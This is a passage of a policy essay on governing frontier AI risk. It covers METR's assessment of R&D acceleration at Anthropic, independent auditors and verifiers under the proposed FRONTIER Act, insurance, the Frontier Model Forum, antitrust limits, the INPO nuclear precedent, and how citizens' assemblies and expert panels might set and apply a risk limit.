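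METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. An index combining many test scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

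Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling in the pace of research, if AI is plausibly a main cause. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

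Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models rather than on observations of current ones.

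Outsiders needed access to the private report to know that the public version sounded more certain than Anthropic was. But METR could not decide what should happen next. Anthropic wrote the threshold, and crossing it requires external review of a heavily redacted report but doesn't automatically stop development. The company's promise to delay still depends largely on what its competitors do.

### Evidence that nobody else could check

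METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and describe in general terms what was missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. Midway through the project, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

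Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might increase the risk that METR was assessing. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR reported that it had few important redactions to disclose for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

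A committee of the British House of Commons tried to see the missing evidence, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company a week later that it could not supply the unredacted report, even to the committee. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. In terms of Buchanan and Keohane's used-car comparison, Anthropic resembles a seller who lets a mechanic inspect the car but withholds most of her notes.

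Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena the evidence. Giving certain officials a legal right to read the full version would be more dependable than a subpoena, because the company would know from the start that they could read it, and the secrets would not have to become public.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of check

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, contains such a right. It would also make auditing, which companies now allow voluntarily, a legal duty. The bill uses California's cut-off for catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage).

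The bill would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would report whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety framework. It could recommend better ways to comply, but it would not have to assess whether the framework permits too much risk.

For that, the bill creates a second kind of check. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body that the Department of Commerce would license. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Its work would go as follows:

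1. The verifier examines unredacted records, systems and staff, and reports at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.
2. It lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough.
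4. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier issues a supplementary report within seven days.
5. If it believes a catastrophe may be imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

The public would see a redacted report, but the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the full version and its supporting evidence. An official who thought the redactions went too far could ask the Under Secretary to review them.

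A verifier alone could not stop a model. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its reports. It sets no specific fine for rejecting a recommendation, although the Under Secretary could require some corrections through regulations. If the verifier found the safeguards inadequate but saw no imminent danger, the developer might be able to continue.

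### Where the verifier chooses a level of risk

Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Congress would thus let developers trade risk for benefits without specifying how many deaths a given benefit can justify.

Take an invented model that should bring $200 billion in benefits and carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 million people. Three verifiers agree on those estimates:

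- The first values each life at $10 million, which is close to the figures US agencies use for safety rules. The expected harm is 0.001 × 10 million × $10 million = $100 billion, so the model passes.
- The second gives deaths in a huge disaster three times as much weight. The expected harm becomes $300 billion, and the model fails.
- The third uses the first verifier's value for a life but counts only benefits that people couldn't get from existing models. It puts these at $60 billion, and the model fails again.

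All three could reasonably say they had applied the definition. They disagree about values, so whether the developer's risk was judged acceptable would depend on which of them it had hired.

The definition also puts no upper limit on harm. By the first verifier's arithmetic, a model worth $101 trillion would pass even if it were certain to kill 10 million people, because their deaths would count as only $100 trillion. Any sane verifier would refuse to approve it, but would have to do so by adding a limit that the definition doesn't contain, or by giving some lives or rights a weight that no amount of money can exceed. The calculation also leaves out who benefits and who bears the risk. A developer's customers and shareholders might receive most of the benefits while people in other countries shared the danger.

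The bill does let a public official, the Under Secretary, take this choice back. Licence applicants must submit a plan with their proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary can approve it only if every part is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. Expert panels may advise on the decision. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, after publishing a draft and taking comments. Those requirements could include a maximum probability of catastrophe or a fixed weight for large disasters. Verifiers would then measure risk against a public standard, which they are suited to do.

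However, the bill doesn't oblige the Under Secretary to settle the question. If the first and second verifiers in the example both got licences, they would choose the risk level, and in practice so would the developers that picked between them. The verifiers would have more authority than a self-appointed panel, since an elected Congress would have created the system. But Congress would have authorised them to strike a balance without telling them how. Britain's Parliament similarly left nuclear limits to HSE, but HSE was a public body and published one set of limits for every operator.

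Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This partly addresses AVERI's concern, raised in *What They're Saying*, a press release from Trahan's office, that Congress might displace state laws before the federal replacements were ready. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, so it doesn't give verifiers a public limit on risk to apply.

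### Auditors under the White House Accord and Illinois law

Some audits will begin without the FRONTIER Act. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters. Their promise implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the companies must choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what they will check.

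Internal controls make a company follow its own rules, for example by requiring the safety team to sign off on a release. They matter because a strict limit is useless if a manager under pressure can quietly ignore it. But controls can enforce a loose limit equally well, so a company that had decided to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe could have excellent controls for keeping the risk at 5%.

From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits that test developers against frameworks the developers write themselves. Auditors will be able to report that a developer didn't follow its framework, but they won't have a state limit for judging whether the framework was strict enough.

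| Check | Standard | Who chooses the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external reviews | Quality of the risk report's evidence and reasoning | Anthropic, with room for the reviewer's judgement |
| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | The main procedures in its policy | Anthropic |
| Audits under the White House Accord | Probably the minimum standards for internal controls | Unclear until the standards appear |
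| Illinois audits | The developer's safety framework | The developer, within state requirements |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audits | The developer's safety framework | The developer, within federal requirements |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Congress in outline, the Under Secretary and verifiers in detail |

### Paying and choosing the auditor

In most of these schemes the developer picks and pays the auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much that can matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that hired their own pollution auditors. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of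 their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this lesson. It forbids developers to make a compliance auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. It also requires the Under Secretary to write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers. But an auditor paid a flat fee still wants the client to renew the contract. Only a handful of companies would count as very large, so a verifier that lost one as a client could lose a fifth or more of its business. Paying verifiers from a levy on developers and assigning them by lot would remove most of that pressure. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative ways to pay auditors.

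An auditor that refuses a company's money is still not fully independent, because it needs the company to grant it access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but it used free *tokens*, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. On its website, METR acknowledges similar support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also admitted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR's findings were unflattering to Anthropic, which suggests that it kept its judgement. A legal right of access would let an auditor criticise a company with less risk of being shut out.

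### Competition between verifiers

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see competition between verifiers as a strength. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues in the statement from Lori Trahan's office that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Rival verifiers might develop better tests than a government department would. But because developers are the customers, verifiers may find it easiest to win their business by demanding less of them.

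When the harm is rare, real-world results are a poor check on whether a verifier is too lenient. Suppose a lenient verifier approves five developers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is about 95% (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95), so the verifier would most likely collect fees for the whole decade without its leniency being exposed.

The bill addresses this by making it possible for a verifier to lose its licence before anyone dies. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to see whether another team reproduces the findings. Frequent, random repeat assessments could expose a lenient verifier in a few months. They would work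 only if the government had staff who could tell which of two conflicting expert reports was right, and had decided what "acceptable" meant.

Victims, however, would have little recourse against a careless verifier. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. There is a case for this, because no small firm could pay for a catastrophe and many would refuse the work if they could be held liable. But the immunity leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main source of the accountability that Freedman promises.

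### A shortage of auditors

METR's study took about half a person-year (0.53) to answer one question about one company. If a proper assessment involved ten questions of that size, twice a year, at five companies, verifiers would need about 53 full-time experts (10 × 2 × 5 × 0.53). Any large accounting firm could afford that many salaries, but there may not be many people who understand frontier training well enough, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

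OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law depends on private auditors as well. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out in an annotated copy that certified assessors don't yet exist. She suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, the government might do the job faster and more independently than a new private industry. A public inspectorate would also avoid the problems of fees and competition. But it would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts, usually at lower pay, so the government would need to exempt it from ordinary salary limits or accept slower work.

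### Whether insurers could set the limit

Insurers might seem able to set a risk tolerance through the market, since they price risk without needing anyone's permission. If a developer's policy pays up to $1 billion and the chance of a full claim is 1 in 1,000 a year, the insurer's expected cost is $1 million a year. If a safeguard halved that chance, the insurer could cut the annual premium by about $500,000, giving the developer a reason to spend up to that amount each year on the safeguard. The insurer could also require an audit before offering cover.

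The price of insurance doesn't reflect the full harm when losses exceed the policy's limit. A disaster that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion in harm at $10 million a life, but the insurer would still pay only $1 billion. At the same 1-in-1,000 chance, the expected harm to the public would be $10 billion a year, and the premium would reflect a ten-thousandth of that. After human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim or pay it. An insurer's risk tolerance depends on how much it can afford to lose, which may have little to do with what the people at risk would accept.

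Insurers can also refuse to cover a danger. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover when buying from frontier developers. A developer that could not get cover could then lose its government contracts. But an exclusion may show only that the insurer cannot estimate the risk, and the developer could keep serving its other customers without cover. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear power accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which capped the industry's liability so that companies could build reactors that private insurers would not fully cover.

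## Could an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum set a common level?

Auditors need a limit to check companies against. If legislators don't set one, developers could agree on one through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications*, which run to July 2026, announce no new members since then.

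### What the Forum can do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require members to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Members must also publicly acknowledge the risks, disclose their guidelines for managing them and help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. Each member needs a safety process that may lead it to delay or suspend a release, but it decides how much risk should trigger a delay.

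The criteria mention no inspections, fines or procedure for expelling a member. An executive director runs the Forum, but representatives of the member companies sit on its board, so any penalty would need the support of firms that might face it themselves.

The Forum's strength is technical cooperation. It has published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects such as biological safety tests and the security of AI agents. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. If one company finds a trick that gets a model to help with a weapon, its rivals can fix the same weakness before anyone exploits it.

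### Why it doesn't claim the choice

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2025 brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, explains why the Forum hasn't set a common limit. The Forum accepts that risk thresholds provide the most direct link between risk and its effects on society, but it considers them too hard to implement for now and treats capability thresholds as a workable compromise. It also warns that choosing a risk threshold would involve "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs", meaning conflicts of values.

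The brief calls for those discussions to involve stakeholders from across the AI "lifecycle", such as developers, deployers and regulators. That list doesn't obviously include people who bear the risk without using AI. Four months later, in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum went further. It said that the final decision on what level of risk is acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse", varied stakeholder input and suitable governance structures.

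A member therefore cannot cite the Forum as evidence that its own level of risk is acceptable. The Forum has in effect conceded that it lacks authorisation, which is more candid than most bodies with a stake in the answer would be. But the concession changes little for its members, because each company keeps the level it chose for itself until somebody organises the public discussion. The Forum's list of publications includes no plan for organising one, though its members could easily afford an independently run citizens' assembly.

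The Forum could still make a public decision easier to carry out. If a legislature set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, developers would need common rules for estimating the risk, counting internal use of a model and dealing with uncertainty. An industry body is well suited to drafting those rules, as long as someone else sets the limit.

### What a common limit could achieve

When each company sets its own policy, every developer is under pressure from its least cautious rival. The Forum's June 2025 report shows that several members had made allowance for this pressure in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that relaxing them didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.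 Google warned that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do much less good when only one company applies them.

These clauses make sense for each company, but together they can let risk gradually grow. The Forum calls this "risk creep", and Raman and colleagues see the same danger in judging models only by their marginal risk. A fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in 2023, would prevent it, but the Forum doubts that developers could keep to one without industry-wide or international standards.

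Some invented figures show why. Suppose five developers are each considering a three-month delay to meet a strict limit:

- If all five delay, each loses $0.5 billion in sales but gains $1 billion from a lower chance of a disaster that would wreck the industry. Each ends up $0.5 billion ahead.
- If one delays alone, it loses $3 billion as customers leave and gets a fifth of the safety benefit. It ends up $2.8 billion behind.
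- If four delay and one doesn't, the fifth takes $2 billion of their business and still gets four-fifths of the safety benefit. It ends up $2.8 billion ahead.

Without an agreement, no company delays, although all five would be better off if they all did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to the AI companies. Assuring each company that its rivals will delay would not solve the problem, though it might in the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe. A company certain that its rivals would delay would still make $2.3 billion more by cheating (2.8 − 0.5), so the agreement would need reliable detection and a penalty larger than that gain.

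More than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026).

A common body could also limit the total risk. If five developers each keep their annual risk to 1 in 100,000, the public faces a total annual risk of about 1 in 20,000. To hold the total at 1 in 100,000, the body could allot each company 1 in 500,000. If a sixth developer arrived, the other five would have to cut their shares to 1 in 600,000 or find grounds to exclude it.

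### Competition law

The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. An agreement among leading AI companies to release models later can look like an agreement to restrict supply, even if its purpose is safety.

Subscribers have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action arguing that the slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Huamani explains that the plaintiffs would accept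 each company slowing down by itself, which is the choice that leaves a company $2.8 billion behind in the example above.

Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than the companies might hope. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The Court held that an argument against competition itself should be made to Congress. AI companies could more easily defend a common way of testing models, which leaves them free to compete, than a common risk limit that restricts when they may sell them.

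The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted government guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One thought a standards organisation might be able to address safety under existing law. The lawyer Evan Miller likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

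Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while Altman saw no need to wait for one. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration was hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a similar complaint that the companies want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

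A company can sincerely fear what it is building and also profit from keeping rivals out, so guessing at motives won't settle the matter. Either way, American law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for rules that would hurt other firms. The Forum's members could jointly propose a risk limit to Congress, with much less legal danger than if they agreed among themselves to adopt it, and elected representatives would then decide.

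### Outsiders and a limit that is too easy to meet

A limit binding all six Forum members would not cover SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, Mistral in France, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. If the members created 60% of the total risk and cut their share by 90%, the total would fall by 54%, or by less if customers moved to careless developers. A trade association, unlike a government, cannot bar a foreign company's product from a country's market.

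Members would also be tempted to choose a limit they already meet. If their yearly risks ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and each had a veto, the riskiest company could block any limit stricter than 1 in 100. The Forum's June report mentions an option with this weakness, in which developers could commit to standards as stringent as the "current ecosystem baseline". This would discourage companies from falling behind the others, but it would treat current practice as good enough before anyone has shown that it is.

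Incumbents may prefer a strict standard when others bear the cost. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used American safety code. They recruited about 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and they won by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to what they had done. AI companies could similarly write rules that only a developer with their budget, or only a closed model, could satisfy.

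A second industry body raises the same concern. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would write standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unclear (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

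李's Chinese account of the plan, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. The authority itself would decide which models are capable enough to need assessment. Some people in the industry worry that it will raise barriers to entry and that makers of open models will have little say in the standards.

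The founders modelled the new AI authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator of American brokers. But FINRA relies heavily on government power. The law requires most brokers to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business, but a developer could leave the AI authority and keep selling its models.

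### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear power offers a more encouraging precedent. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the problem, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined.

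The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. They also had a direct financial reason to worry about each other's plants, because since 1975 federal law had required every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at one plant cost more than its private insurance covered.

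INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. Some of them work at other utilities, so they know the usual ways of hiding a problem. The team spends about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews and comparing the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then reports to the company's chief executive and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a closed annual meeting, chief executives learned how one another's plants had done. Rees found that embarrassment in front of their peers strongly motivated them to spend money on improvements.

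Insurance adds to the pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacing lost electricity. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Leaving the institute would therefore be expensive, although no law forbids it.

INPO's dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly told the company's leaders and directors that the problem was how the company ran its plants. The company's two top executives soon left, and the plant reopened in 1989. Rees compares the NRC to a gorilla in the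 closet. Utilities took INPO's private advice more seriously because the regulator could close a plant that ignored it.

Safety improved after INPO's creation. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the mid-1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant, which workers discovered in 2002. Acid had eaten through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure.

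INPO enforced high standards, but the NRC chose how much nuclear risk Americans should bear. The President had appointed the NRC's commissioners and the Senate had confirmed them. They set safety goals in 1986, after public workshops, written comments and a trial period. Under these goals, nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already faced, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer. Americans then had about a 5-in-10,000 yearly chance of dying in an accident, so the first goal allowed an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

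A public can also refuse a risk that inspectors consider well managed. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf. Even if an inspector had given the operators top marks for competence, voters would still have had to decide whether Austria should have nuclear power.

| Body | Must companies join? | Inspections | Penalties | Public regulator behind it |
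|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | No, but their insurer requires it | About every two years | Poor ratings, higher premiums, pressure on executives | NRC |
| FINRA | Yes, for most brokers | Yes | Fines, suspension, expulsion | SEC |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | None in its published criteria | None in its published criteria | None |
| Planned AI standards authority | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None planned |

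AI companies would find it hard to copy INPO even if a regulator backed them. In the 1980s, most American utilities had a monopoly in their area, and state regulators let them recover reasonable costs from customers, so a utility lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. AI companies compete for customers and researchers, and a safety inspector from a rival might learn how to build a better model.

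INPO also keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant workers will speak freely. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports that a campaign group had requested eight years earlier. Secrecy may help inspectors find faults, but it would be much harder to defend if the same body also chose how much risk the public should bear.

### An interim floor or a substitute for regulation

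The main advantage of industry standards is speed. The nuclear utilities created INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, while the NRC took seven years to adopt its safety goals. AI companies could likewise agree on minimum tests and safeguards while Congress debates a law. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want outsiders to examine frontier models before release. An industry rule requiring this would catch some dangerous models, and legislators could later copy whatever worked. The rule would set a minimum if every government remained free to demand more.

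Standards without penalties have a poor record, however. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At first it had no outside inspections or serious sanctions. In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found no evidence that members cut pollution faster. If anything, members improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers could join for the reputation and leave the effort to others. An AI standard with no penalties would encourage the same behaviour.

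Self-regulation can also weaken the case for public rules, because a government that doesn't want to regulate can point to the industry's efforts as a reason to wait. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to a self-regulatory framework following September's White House Accord. The companies are only partly to blame. Stan notes that they first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, and turned to a private one after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. 李 reports that the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

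Even INPO delayed public rules. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or guidance on training nuclear workers. In 1985 the NRC chose to rely on INPO's accreditation of training programmes, and issued a policy statement rather than binding rules. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had wanted mandatory requirements. The NRC issued them in 1993. Programmes that INPO had accredited could generally satisfy the new rule, so utilities had to change little, but they now had a legal duty to keep training their workers properly.

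## Would combining these bodies work, and what would bind the developers?

An industry body could apply one risk limit to several developers, but someone else would have to choose the limit. Assemblies, experts and auditors can each do only part of the work too, so an obvious idea is to give each body the part it does best:

1. A citizens' assembly chooses the highest yearly chance of catastrophe that the public should accept.
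2. Experts translate that limit into capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires.
3. Auditors use non-public information to check whether a developer has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards work.
4. An industry body writes common tests and counting rules, so that a threshold means the same thing at every company.
5. Developers commit to stop training or releasing any model that would break the limit.

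Developers have to commit to following the assembly's answer before they hear it, because if they can decide afterward, the answer is only advice.

### Proposals that resemble it

Several published proposals contain parts of this procedure. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that an assembly decide how much risk society should bear, while specialists diagnose technical incidents. The assembly would also review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. This review would be a useful addition because members might otherwise never learn what experts and developers had done with the number they had set.

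For the second step, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* is a sign of danger, such as how much of a simulated cyberattack a model can complete alone. A *key control indicator* shows how well a safeguard works, such as the share of misuse attempts that a monitoring system blocks. For a given risk limit, each level of danger requires a minimum level of control. Suppose the limit for cyberattacks is 1 in 200,000 a year. If a model would carry a 1-in-10,000 risk without monitoring, the monitors must block 95% of attempts. For a more capable model with a 1-in-2,000 risk, they must block 99%. A developer that can't achieve this must pause development.

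Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the limit through democratic processes and that, until they do, developers should state a limit themselves and consult the public about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of the companies' policies, gave one developer's framework 0% for such consultation.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) addresses the third and fourth steps. It proposes a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, which outsiders could audit now and a public body could enforce later. Companies could still set stricter limits. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the paper multiplies the expected number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, compares the results with and without AI, and adjusts for how freely people can get the model. The method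 produced figures for cyberattacks, though many of the inputs were the researchers' own placeholders. For biological weapons, there was too little evidence to produce a figure. The combined procedure therefore needs a rule for when experts cannot give an estimate, and it may need that rule most for biological weapons, which could kill millions.

The fifth step corresponds to a scale in *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) that measures how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. At level 1, the process only informs the organisation. Anthropic's public constitution arguably reached this level. At level 2, the organisation carries out the result unless it uses a veto procedure it set beforehand. At level 3, the result is binding. At level 4, the organisation has also promised to start a binding process whenever a stated condition arises. At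 level 5, the democratic system itself decides when and how to use such processes.

A binding risk limit would need at least level 3. Ovadya and colleagues give safety thresholds for new models as a plausible subject for democratic decisions, because outsiders bear the harms and cannot easily opt out. They also describe Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on individual posts (level 4) but only advises on Meta's general policies (level 1). Meta kept the final say over those policies, and a risk limit is a policy of that kind.

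### Dividing a limit: an illustration

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assembly accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that AI causes a catastrophe. Five developers share this limit equally, and each divides its share equally among four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Each developer may then run a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000 for each kind (10,000 × 5 × 4 = 200,000).

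Five experts estimate the yearly biological risk from one developer's new model, with its safeguards in place. Their answers are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 50,000, 1 in 300,000, 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Whether the developer may release the model depends on how the panel combines them:

| Rule | Combined estimate | Multiple of the limit | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | No |
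| Ordinary average | 1 in 4,900 | 41 | No |
| Geometric mean (an average of ratios) | 1 in 94,000 | 2.1 | No |
| Median (the middle estimate) | 1 in 300,000 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Lowest estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | Yes |

If the panel used the ordinary average, the developer would need the assembly to loosen its limit 41-fold to pass. It could also pass by persuading the panel to use the median instead.

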